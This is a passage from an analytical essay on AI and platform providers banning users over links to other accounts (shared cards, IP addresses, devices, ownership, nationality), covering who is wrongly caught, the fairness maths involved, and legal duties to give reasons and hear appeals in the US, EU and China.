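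This argument is weaker for an AI company. Airbnb can't see who actually stays at a property, so it has to guess from the booking. An AI company can usually see what people do with an account after they log in. If a banned scammer borrows his girlfriend's account, the scam will probably show up in the account's prompts, and the provider can act then. A provider that doesn't keep prompts is in a position closer to Airbnb's.

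Airbnb also gave an example of a much more reliable link. It removes someone for a serious incident and cancels their future bookings, and then a new account books the same stay with the same card. A couple may share a card, but it is very unlikely that one of them would independently choose the same house on the same dates. The new account is very likely an attempt to get round the ban, whoever opened it. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a new account that uses a banned user's card and continues the same unfinished phishing campaign.

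Outsiders can't judge the policy's accuracy. Airbnb wouldn't tell Vice how often it bans people by association or when it started doing so. It did admit that banning the parents of the right-wing activist Lauren Southern was a mistake, and it apologised. In *Airbnb Admits to Banning People for Being ‘Closely Associated’ With Bad Guests*, advocacy groups told Gizmodo that the policy looked difficult or even impossible to enforce fairly. Their view seems right about couples, but it may be too pessimistic about cases like the repeated booking.

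### Google Play and the developer's old clients

Google applies an even broader rule to people who publish apps in its store. Google's *Enforcement Process* states that when Google terminates a developer account, it also permanently suspends "any related Google Play developer accounts". The developer loses every app in the store, along with the apps' users, statistics and ratings. Google allows one appeal per termination and reinstates accounts in appropriate circumstances, such as when it made an error.

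Without a rule like this, a developer who had spread malware could keep doing so from a second account. Google reports that it banned more than 80,000 developer accounts in 2025 for trying to publish harmful apps. Many of the people behind them probably tried to come back.

Two accounts may be called "related" because they have the same owner, or only because one person worked on both for a month. In *account is terminated for unknow reason*, a post on Google's help forum, a game developer describes losing an account just as a new puzzle game was ready for testing. Google's notice referred to violations by "this or associated, previously-terminated" accounts. The developer, who had freelanced for six years, says that none of the clients' accounts had been terminated and that each appeal brought the same email.

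A petition called *Google Terminated Our Start-up By Terminating Our Google Play Publisher Account* makes a similar complaint. Google told the start-up that there was a "strong indication" its account was sharing information with a terminated account, and that the decision was final. The founders sent evidence about games they had transferred and freelancers they had hired, but they were guessing what the link was.

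Both stories are one-sided, and Google may have had good evidence that it didn't share. A dishonest developer would also claim to have no idea what the link was. But the risk to freelancers doesn't depend on whether these two were telling the truth. Suppose a freelancer has worked on 30 clients' accounts, and each client has a 1% chance of being banned at some point. If those chances are independent, the freelancer has a 26% chance of being linked to at least one banned account, compared with 1% for an employee who has only worked for one company.

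Consultants who set up AI tools for other businesses are in much the same position. They may log in to dozens of customers' accounts from one laptop, so a ban on one customer could spread to the consultant and then to every other customer. The shared laptop is strong evidence that the same person used all the accounts, but it doesn't show who owned them or who decided what they were for. A provider could reduce this risk by recording each person's role in an account and when that role began and ended. If a customer starts sending scam messages a year after the consultant's last login, the old link is hardly a reason to suspect the consultant, and even less a reason to suspect the other customers.

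## Which innocent users are most likely to be caught?

Rules based on links are hardest on innocent people who share a lot with strangers, like the freelancer with 30 clients. Others include students in computer rooms, staff whose employer pays for everyone, and phone users in countries with few internet addresses.

### How a stricter rule can widen the gap

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1 million innocent users. People in the private group have their own laptops and home connections, and average 0.02 false links to abusive accounts. People in the shared group rely on libraries, mobile networks and borrowed devices, and average 0.2.

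Suppose that false links arise independently and that everyone in a group is equally exposed to them. The number of links per person then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent rare events. If the average is λ:

chance of at least one link = 1 − e^(−λ)

chance of at least two links = 1 − (1 + λ)e^(−λ)

| Rule | Wrongly flagged, private group | Wrongly flagged, shared group | Ratio |
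|---|---|---|---|
| Flag anyone with one link | 19,801 | 181,269 | 9 to 1 |
| Flag anyone with two links | 197 | 17,523 | 89 to 1 |

Requiring two links cuts the total number of wrongful flags by 91%, but the private group's risk falls by 99% and the shared group's by only 90%. The gap widens because someone who is ten times as likely to have one false link is roughly a hundred times as likely to have two. A provider that looked only at the total could easily miss that 99% of the remaining mistakes affect the shared group.

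The gap could be even wider because false links tend to cluster. Suppose that 10% of the shared group use a library where everyone picks up two false links, and the other 90% have none. The average is still 0.2, but both rules now flag the same 100,000 people, so the stricter rule doesn't protect the shared group at all.

### Phone users behind one address

Many people share an IP address with strangers without knowing it. The older and still common type of IP address allows only 4.3 billion combinations, and the largest blocks went to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago. Internet providers elsewhere often have more customers than addresses, so they assign each address to hundreds or thousands of customers.

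In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied the effects in 2025 for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. They first collected addresses of known type. More than 200,000 were shared by an internet provider's customers, 180,000 belonged to VPNs or similar services, and almost 900,000 each served a single subscriber. They identified the provider-shared addresses by tracing traffic routes from over 9,000 measurement devices and searching public address records for names that suggested sharing.

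They then trained software to recognise the three types from Cloudflare's traffic logs, mainly by how varied the traffic was. The software classified 98% of test addresses correctly.

Websites restricted the number of requests from provider-shared addresses three times as often as from other addresses. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason is that many people use each shared address. A thousand ordinary customers send more requests than one household, so they reach a limit sooner. Bots don't explain the difference, because Cloudflare attributed just under 5% of requests to bots at the median address of each kind, and the average was lower for shared addresses (7%) than for others (13.1%).

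The study counts addresses, but restricting one shared address can inconvenience a thousand people. It may therefore understate how unequally people are affected. However, a temporary limit on requests is much milder than a ban, and the study doesn't show that any AI company bans people who share addresses more often than other users.

A rule that links accounts just because they share an IP address would do the most harm where internet providers put many customers behind one address. Such shared addresses are especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and those in Africa seem to have the most people behind them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts is abusive, and abusive accounts are scattered at random. An innocent user who shares an address with three other accounts has a 0.3% chance of sharing it with an abuser, compared with 63% for a user who shares it with 999 others.

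An AI company could use similar software to find crowded addresses and give them less weight when linking accounts. This would sometimes help the wrong people, because the software's main error was to mistake VPN and proxy addresses for ones that internet providers share among customers. The company would also have to look for crowded addresses in rich countries, since Cloudflare notes that employees may share one through a company VPN.

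### Employees suspended together

Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost more than 60 Claude accounts in April 2026. Its staff also lost their chat histories and Claude's connections to their other software until Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours, Tom's Hardware reports.

Most of what is public about the case comes from Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, who posted a screenshot of Anthropic's email. In it, Anthropic said that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its Usage Policy, and that its team had reviewed them. The email didn't identify the signals or the rule.

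It isn't clear who decided that the ban was a mistake. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) attributes "false positive" to Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* instead quotes Molina as writing, "Apparently, it was a false positive." He may have been repeating what Anthropic told him or inferring it from getting the accounts back.

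The only source for the other case is a post in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* by alpinisme, a pseudonymous employee of an agricultural technology company. About 70 people at the company woke up one Monday to emails saying that their Claude accounts had been suspended. Each email included a link for a personal appeal, so alpinisme assumed that the ban was individual and tried to remember what might have caused it. The staff realised that the ban covered the whole organisation only when they talked to each other.

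The post speculates that conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites might have been responsible. This guess is plausible, because some fertilisers can be used in explosives. The company had heard nothing from Anthropic a day and a half later, so there is no explanation from the provider to compare with the post.

The suspension seems to have been poorly targeted. The company also had an API account with the same administrators, and alpinisme says that its keys kept working and that Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it. If Anthropic suspected only one or two employees, it had no obvious reason to suspend the other 68 or so, and if it believed the whole company was dangerous, it still let employees use the API. The administrators could no longer check how anyone was using the API because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

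Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* describes a clearer approach, in which the login screen lists any organisation on hold. With that notice, alpinisme would still have lost access but would not have had to search for something they had personally done wrong.

If a service suspends everyone in an organisation for one person's conduct, employees of larger organisations are at greater risk. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of triggering a suspension, rightly or wrongly. Someone working alone has that same chance of losing access, but each person in an organisation of 70 has a 6.8% chance, almost all of it due to colleagues.

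Suspending a whole organisation makes sense if its administrators are behind the abuse, or if the provider can't tell its users apart. When each employee has a separate login, the provider can usually tell them apart, so it should start with the flagged account.

### Who owns the company?

Some users lose access because of who owns their employer. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

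Anthropic argues on security grounds that China can legally compel its companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary in another country could end up building tools for the Chinese military or using Claude's answers to train a competing model. The argument concerns what an owner or a government could later force a subsidiary to do, and doesn't accuse any subsidiary of misconduct. Nobody can rule out this risk by reading a subsidiary's prompts.

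The objection is that the rule treats very different companies alike. If the founder of a 40-person kitchen design firm in Lyon sells 51% of the shares to a Chinese furniture maker, the staff lose access to Claude even though their work hasn't changed. The risk to national security is hard to see, and the employees can regain access only by finding another job.

Dishonest companies can also avoid the ownership rule more easily than honest ones, by buying access through the resellers that Anthropic has described, whose accounts don't reveal who owns the customer. But without the rule, a Chinese AI laboratory could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and openly buy as much access as it liked. Anthropic still has to rely on account linking to detect hidden purchases.

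The rule is therefore reasonable as a condition of sale, but ownership shouldn't count as evidence of misuse. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rule, since one of its stated concerns is that these companies could compete with American ones. An exception for low-risk businesses would address much of the objection, although Anthropic would have to check which businesses qualified.

The announcement doesn't explain how the 50% threshold applies to indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the firm in Lyon, the Chinese company can control the firm with an economic stake of only 36%. Anthropic could probably still bar the firm under the broader test of control.

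### A time zone is not an identity

In 2026, users discovered that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was secretly checking for signs of a connection to China. Okta's description of the system as covering "Asian time zones" makes it sound far broader than it was.

In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) inspected the code and found that it checked for only two time zones, both in mainland China. The code ran only when a user had set Claude Code to send requests somewhere other than Anthropic's usual address, for example through a reseller or an employer's own server. It also compared that destination with a list of Chinese technology companies, AI laboratories and apparent resellers.

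Anthropic has confirmed the check existed. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) quotes Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, as calling it an experiment meant to "prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the check in the next release.

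A computer's time zone combined with the destination of its requests is much better evidence than the time zone alone. A request sent through a known reseller from a computer on Shanghai time probably comes from someone avoiding Anthropic's regional restrictions. But a Chinese engineer in Toronto who keeps her laptop on her parents' time, and whose employer routes requests through its own server, would also match on the time zone. She should not be flagged unless her employer is on the list of destinations.

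A reseller who learned about the check could change a computer's clock settings in seconds. Once a signal like this becomes known, it mostly catches people who have no reason to hide it. Neither Schmalbach nor The Decoder reports that Anthropic banned anyone because of the check, so its effect on innocent users is unknown.

### Users with Russian passports

Nationality differs from both location and ownership because people keep it when they move. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints from Russian citizens who lost their accounts immediately after an identity check. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Others were in Georgia and Armenia.

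Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its published policy restricts access by region without mentioning citizenship. According to the article, Anthropic uses identity checks for access to certain capabilities and for routine security, safety and legal compliance.

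The timing suggests that the passport mattered. But these users may not be typical of Russians abroad. Anthropic doesn't check everyone, and one reason it can ask for identification is that an account appears to have been used from an unsupported country. Someone who had recently visited family in Moscow and used Claude there through a VPN might have been banned whatever passport they held. Russians who passed the check would also have had little reason to post about it. Meduza reports that some Chinese citizens passed, which makes a blanket ban on citizens of unsupported countries less likely.

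Alternatively, Anthropic may treat a passport as evidence of where its holder lives. Meduza reports that the bans affected people living outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. If Anthropic does this, it is confusing citizenship with residence, and a visa or a local tenancy agreement would be better evidence. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often residents of supported countries fail the check, broken down by passport.

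The user in Georgia received an email almost identical to Belo's, with the same assurance that staff had reviewed the signals. It was probably a standard letter, so it is weak evidence that anyone looked closely at his case. It also said he had violated the Usage Policy, which would be misleading if the real problem was his passport.

Governments can impose nationality rules too. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order didn't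 depend on anything a particular foreign user had done.

Customers of proxy resellers and scientists at distrusted institutions face similar problems, because a provider may know a lot about the reseller or the employer but very little about the person.

### Victims of theft

Linking accounts is especially unfair to people whose keys, logins or cards have been stolen, because the offender creates the link. They can end up connected to a fraud network even if they are careful about whom they work with.

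Some sellers of illicit accounts seem to expect these victims to be banned. One told Okta's researchers that a newly created account was better than a hacked one, because a hacked account was more likely to get shut down. This is weak evidence, since the seller was offering created accounts and had a history of cheating customers. But the claim makes sense, because a stolen account may suddenly show a new country, a new device and far more traffic, while a new account has no past behaviour to compare against.

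If the provider bans a hijacked account, the thief moves on to another, and the owner loses years of conversations. Cancelling the stolen key or forcing a new login would stop the abuse just as quickly. The provider could then ask the owner about activity before the takeover and treat later activity as the thief's.

Providers can also make stolen credentials less useful by issuing short-lived tokens. Okta points out that an ordinary API key keeps working after someone copies it, whereas a short-lived token soon expires. Short-lived tokens might help small customers most, since these customers are less likely to have security staff who would notice a leaked key.

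A stolen card can cause its owner trouble long after the theft. If a provider permanently blocks every card used by a fraudulent account, it may reject the card when the owner tries to open her own account. Her bank's record that she disputed the charge would be strong evidence in her favour, but it can help only if the provider lets her present it.

### Can a rule be equally fair to every group?

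A provider that wants its linking rule to treat two groups of users equally could define equal treatment in two ways. It could aim for equal false positive rates, so that innocent people in both groups have the same chance of being flagged, or for equal precision, so that a flagged account is equally likely to be abusive in either group. These aims conflict if one group contains more abuse than the other.

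Take two groups of 1 million accounts, and a rule that catches 80% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones in both:

| | Group with 1% abuse | Group with 0.1% abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts flagged | 8,000 | 800 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 89% | 44% |

Innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. But in the low-abuse group, most flagged accounts belong to innocent people, so if a provider banned every flagged account in that group, most of the bans would be mistakes.

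With good enough evidence, the provider could cut the false positive rate in the low-abuse group to about 0.01% while still catching 80% of abusers, which would raise precision in that group to 89%. An innocent person in the high-abuse group would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as one in the low-abuse group, only because more people in their group are abusive.

The conflict follows from how the rates are related. If p is the base rate, R the recall and P the precision, then:

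false positive rate = R × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P

If recall and precision are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only useful exception is a rule that never flags an innocent account. The provider could equalise the false positive rate and precision by letting recall differ, but in this example it could catch only about 8% of abusers in the high-abuse group, which would be unfair to the victims of the other 92%.

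For bans, equal false positive rates seem the better aim, because an innocent person's risk shouldn't depend on how many offenders use the same network or come from the same country. Precision still matters when the provider decides what to do with a flag. In the low-abuse group, where most flags are wrong, the provider has even more reason to check each account before acting.

This conflict doesn't justify the gap between the private and shared groups at the start. Everyone in both groups was innocent, so their base rates were the same and false links caused the entire gap. The provider could narrow it by giving less weight to crowded addresses and borrowed devices.

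The provider could also easily mistake that gap for a real difference in behaviour. If it banned everyone with one link and then estimated abuse from its own bans, it would conclude that 18% of the shared group and 2% of the private group were abusive, when the true figure for both is zero. Blind review of random samples from each group would avoid this mistake.

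## What reasons and appeals are owed to a user banned over a link?

Even a carefully designed linking rule will cause some wrongful bans, and the people affected need a way to find out what happened and object. What a provider owes them depends partly on the law and partly on whether a link can justify a ban.

### The argument from individual responsibility

The moral case against banning people by association has two premises and a conclusion:

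- Sanctions should answer to a person's own conduct.
- A link to an offender is not conduct.
- Therefore, a link alone cannot justify a sanction.

This argument is convincing when the link itself is the reason for the ban. But a link can also be evidence of what someone did. A shared laptop may show that a banned scammer has opened a second account, and closing that account is a response to the scammer's own conduct. So the argument rules out banning Marta's colleagues for sharing her company card, but it doesn't rule out banning a second account that Marta secretly controls.

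A provider can reasonably ban an account as a precaution without proof of guilt, just as banks freeze cards after strange purchases without accusing the cardholder of anything. But this justifies the restriction only for as long as the provider needs to check. The Beijing Internet Court took this view in a case described in Legal Daily's *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (2026). A payment company had warned an online marketplace that two orders from a merchant named Zhou looked fraudulent, and the marketplace froze his money. The court accepted the freeze as reasonable at first, but ordered the marketplace to release the money because it never told Zhou how long the freeze would last and never checked the orders with the payment company or the cardholders.

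If a provider tells a user in a ban notice that she violated its policy, it can't then defend the ban as a precaution rather than an accusation.

Another reply is that a company may choose its customers. This answers a user who claims a right to an account, but a bad reason for refusing her is still bad. The freedom to choose also has legal limits. In July 2026, an antitrust panel of Frankfurt's Higher Regional Court temporarily barred Meta from keeping an influencer's Instagram account deactivated, according to *OLG Frankfurt* by LHR, the law firm that represented the influencer. Competition law restricts dominant companies, and an AI provider with several strong rivals may not be dominant. But if providers shared lists of banned users, one false link could shut someone out of all of them.

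In some cases, the link is itself conduct. In another Beijing case, a user named Zhang lent out his account, and the platform permanently banned it from posting after it was used to publish sexual content to attract traffic. Zhang argued that he hadn't been using it, but the court ruled against him because he had lent it voluntarily and should have foreseen the risk. OpenAI likewise lists inappropriate sharing of accounts or API keys among its reasons for deactivation. Evading a ban is also conduct. Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online legal collection, includes a first-instance ruling that a platform could terminate an account whose holder kept running channels the platform had blocked.

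Lending an account to a scammer is a different offence from running a scam. A fair notice would accuse the lender only of lending, which someone whose password was stolen hasn't done.

### Personal guilt in US law

US courts have often rejected guilt by association. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the Supreme Court sided with several organisations that the Attorney General had listed as Communist without notice or a hearing. The government used the list to judge its employees' loyalty. The justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that people facing a serious loss should learn the case against them and have a chance to answer it.

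In *Scales v. United States* (1961), a case about a Communist Party member, the Supreme Court said that guilt is personal. It held that the government could punish someone for membership only if he was an active member, knew of the group's illegal aims and intended to further them. The Court found that the evidence against Scales met this standard and upheld his conviction.

In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants, and some supporters of the boycott had used violence. The state's courts held participants liable for the merchants' lost earnings. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because belonging to a group with some violent members was not enough to make a person liable. The merchants had to show that the group itself had unlawful goals and that the individual intended to further them.

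A provider could borrow this reasoning to clear Jonas, who had no intention of deceiving anyone when he translated Marta's reviews.

But no court would force a provider to follow these cases, because the constitutional rights behind them restrict governments, not private companies. The cases could matter if a government ordered a provider to ban particular people. Otherwise, a banned American has to rely on the contract or an ordinary statute, which often fails. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, a federal appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. The court held that Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over other people's content, protected Meta because it had acted as a publisher. The same defence might not work for an AI company, since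 banning someone from a private chatbot has little to do with publishing.

Court decisions about AI accounts are still scarce. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. His ex-girlfriend had sued the company, saying that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued.

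Her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), alleges that OpenAI had banned the man earlier for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologised to him. If that is true, OpenAI wrongly lifted a ban after an appeal, a failure that critics of wrongful bans rarely consider. Reviewers should have to record why they lift a ban as well as why they impose one, because wrongly lifting one may put other people in danger.

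### What the Digital Services Act requires

European users have more rights on paper. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives different rights depending on the type of service. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains who has to comply with the three articles that matter most here:

| Article | Who has to comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users | A clear and specific statement of reasons |
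| 20 | Medium-sized and large online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public | A free internal appeal for six months, overseen by qualified staff |
| 21 | The same platforms | Access to an outside dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform |

A statement of reasons has to include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any relevant use of automation and the ways to appeal. Software may write the statement, but the company can't let software alone decide an internal appeal. If a tip led to the ban, the company reveals who sent it only when strictly necessary, for example when the user needs to know who owns a trademark to contest a trademark claim. A user banned after a tip from another AI company would therefore probably not learn which company sent it.

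### Which AI services fall under it?

Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, a first for an AI chatbot. The designation brings audits and risk assessments, but it doesn't settle whether a banned user can demand reasons or an appeal, because Article 17, on reasons, applies to hosting services, and Articles 20 and 21, on appeals, apply to online platforms.

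Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is part search engine and part platform. They consider it a hosting service because it stores users' prompts. Its most platform-like feature is custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up and can share. They acknowledge that scholars disagree on whether search engines count as hosting services. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation doesn't separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it is unclear whether the chat function will ever get its own.

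Suppose OpenAI closes the account of a woman in Lisbon because she and a scammer have used the same tablet. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, OpenAI owes her a statement of reasons. Her argument for an internal appeal and access to an outside dispute body would be strongest if she had also published a custom GPT. On a narrower view, the law may cover only her use of search, even though she has lost the whole account.

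The companies' documents point towards the narrower view. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a user count for ChatGPT search alone, about 185.6 million a month in the EU, and doesn't name an outside dispute body. Anthropic accepts that some chatbot features are covered, and search is presumably one of them, since its report includes the blocking of web addresses.

### A gap for people banned over links

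Article 17 also may not cover every ban over a linked account. The text quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* covers restrictions imposed because "the information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks the service's terms, and a ban over a shared card may not depend on anything the user wrote. On a strict reading, a scammer would be entitled to an explanation, but an innocent person banned for sharing the scammer's card would not.

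Husovec interprets the law's references to content as including users' behaviour, which would help people banned for evading a block. This interpretation would less clearly help someone whose only connection to the abuse is another person's behaviour. A court might still apply the law to that person by treating payment and registration details as information the user provided.

Providers also don't have to explain restrictions on "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception aimed mainly at spam bots. If a provider mistakenly includes a small online shop in a cluster of spammers, it may believe it owes the shop no explanation, and the shop may not find out about the mistake. The exception usually wouldn't cover political propaganda, which isn't commercial, so accounts banned for an influence operation could have a stronger claim to an explanation than the shop.

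### Automated decisions and the right to see your data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a chatbot is a platform. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. But the person can then generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

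In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a vendor's fraud score could count as an automated decision if an AI company nearly always bans accounts above a certain score, even if an employee carries out the ban.

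An Amsterdam appeal court examined this kind of human review the same year. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers for alleged fraud without speaking to them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber claimed that a team in Kraków had investigated each case but didn't show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati, a law firm, reports that the court found the decisions were based solely on automated processing. WageIndicator's summary is inconsistent on this point, since it also reports that humans were meaningfully involved.

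The court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the personal data behind the decisions, so they could check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. Uber's trade secrets didn't justify a complete refusal. The company was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day of delay (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

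In a parallel case, drivers for the taxi app Ola asked to see the "fraud probability score" it had given them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it, which is a useful test for any AI provider. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* adds that the court rejected the companies' argument that revealing information about fraud allegations would undermine their security.

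These rulings would help some banned AI users more than others. The drivers had lost their income, and a freelance programmer who can't finish a contract without Claude is in a similar position. Someone who used a free account for recipes would struggle to show a significant effect. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company such as Belo couldn't use it for itself. Anyone can ask for their own data, but a provider can withhold details that would identify someone else, so a user might learn that a device counted against her without learning whose account it matched.

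EU lawmakers may still change these rules. The law firm Legance (2026) reported in May that negotiations over a proposal to revise the GDPR were deadlocked.

### What providers tell banned users now

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". This commitment is weaker than Article 17, which requires reasons when it applies. Users can appeal, but OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by filing clearly unfounded reports.

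The notices that users describe vary in detail. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan reports that OpenAI closed his organisation's account in March 2026 without naming a violation, rejected his appeal within a day and told him it would consider no others. In *Account Deactivated*, another user describes a July email that identified the organisation he had lost access to but gave no reason beyond activity that OpenAI's policies didn't allow. A third user knew the accusation and put it in the title of a post, *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"*. This detail helps, but an innocent user would still have to guess which conversation, or whose, caused the ban.

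These accounts are one-sided, and some of the writers may have broken the rules. But OpenAI does make mistakes. When rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug, the reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. Users affected by the bug couldn't show that their conduct wasn't the cause.

Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. The list doesn't mention links to other accounts, although a link could be evidence for any of the three. Users have to log in to reach the appeal form, so someone whose account was stolen may be unable to appeal. Banned users can usually export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation.

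For one of Marta's eight uninvolved colleagues, a useful notice might read:

"We suspended your account on May 4 because it uses the same payment card as an account we banned for fake reviews. Software found the match and an employee confirmed it. We found no fake reviews in your own chats. If your employer or a relative pays for your account, please send us evidence of this by November 4."

An employee who had to write the third sentence might well decide not to suspend the account at all.

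### Do reasons teach offenders how to hide?

Providers have a serious objection to notices like this, because an operator who learns that a card exposed his accounts will use a different one next time. He will also avoid a signal like Claude Code's time-zone check if a notice reveals it.

But keeping the reasons secret hinders honest users more than large operators. An operator who wants to know which of five features got an account banned can open five new accounts, each sharing one feature with it, and see which ones the provider bans. If none are banned, he can test all ten pairs of features with ten more accounts. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can easily spare 15, but someone with only one account can't run this experiment and has to guess. A provider can make such tests harder by banning accounts after random delays, which would protect its methods more than refusing to explain bans.

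The Beijing Internet Court rejected a platform's argument that it didn't have to explain its detection method because the method was a trade secret, Legal Daily reported in November. The platform had hidden a text by a user named Tang and stopped him posting because its software had classified the text as unlabelled AI-generated content. The court reasoned that only the platform could see how the software had reached its result, and ordered it to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. The court asked for a reasonable explanation of the decision, not the software itself, and its ruling doesn't apply outside China.

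A provider can often apply the same distinction by naming the type of link without the details. An employee who learns that the link was a payment card knows to mention her employer. A scammer learns something too, but he probably already knows that companies compare cards. The exact threshold or a rare piece of request metadata would help him more and her much less. For a signal like that, the provider could say only that technical data from the user's software matched another account. Naming only the type also protects the other account's holder, whose identity the user usually doesn't need.

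Independent reviewers could examine what the provider can't safely reveal. They would need full access to the links, the other accounts and the provider's reasoning, which Article 21 bodies don't always get even in ordinary content disputes. The user would still need notice, because she may know facts that the reviewer doesn't. For example, a reviewer may see that two accounts used one tablet without knowing that the woman in Lisbon bought it second-hand in March.

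The provider could also delay the explanation until an investigation ends. A short delay makes sense if a notice would alert other members of a scam ring. But an innocent user stays locked out in the meantime, and evidence that could clear her may disappear. Where Article 17 applies, the provider generally has to give reasons by the time the restriction begins, although the reasons need only be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". That wording may allow a vague first notice and a fuller one later. The appeal period should then start with the fuller notice, because a user who waits seven months for it would otherwise have missed the six-month limit.

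### What can a user show to rebut a link?

A user who knows the type of link can often explain it:

| Link | Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | An employer or relative pays | A letter from the employer, or the cardholder's confirmation |
| IP address | A university, workplace or mobile network | Proof of enrolment or employment, or the internet provider's own records |
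| Device | Bought second-hand, or borrowed from a library | A dated receipt, or a note from the library |
| Prompt template | Copied from a course or tutorial | The original document or web page |
| Key or login | Stolen | The bank's record of a dispute, and the dates of unfamiliar activity |

OpenAI's appeal instructions fit the last row well, because the company asks for the dates of any suspected compromise and details of charges the user doesn't recognise. For the other rows, the user would have to guess what to send under "relevant context" unless the notice had named the link.

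A receipt dated March shows that the woman in Lisbon didn't own the tablet in January, when the scammer was using it, so it is strong evidence that they are different people. A letter from Marta's employer answers only part of the accusation, because it explains the shared card but doesn't show that a colleague stayed out of the fake reviews. The colleague's prompts would be better evidence of that, and the provider already has them.

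Innocent people also can't prove some things. For example, nobody has a document showing that they have never met a particular stranger. In Tang's case, the court considered it unrealistic to demand drafts of a text written on the spot. So the provider should first have to show why the link suggests a common operator. The user should then only have to offer a plausible alternative explanation that staff can check.

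Staff need to check documents because offenders can forge them. In another Beijing case, a marketplace had penalised a trading company for inflated prices. The company had never bought the goods, but its legal representative paid someone to produce 70 false invoices and submitted a fake purchase contract. The court dismissed the company's claims and fined the representative. The court's vice-president warned that some businesses now mass-produce appeals and lawsuits, and that some of them forge evidence. Records that the provider already holds, such as billing history and login times, are harder to fake than an uploaded letter.

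If an appeal succeeds, the provider should correct the link as well as restore the account. Otherwise, the software may find the same match the next night and ban the user again. The provider should also reopen every other ban that depended on the link. Once one of Marta's colleagues has shown that the company pays for everyone, the other seven shouldn't have to prove it separately. In the Dutch childcare case, by contrast, clearing the agency didn't help its customers.

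### The privacy cost of linking

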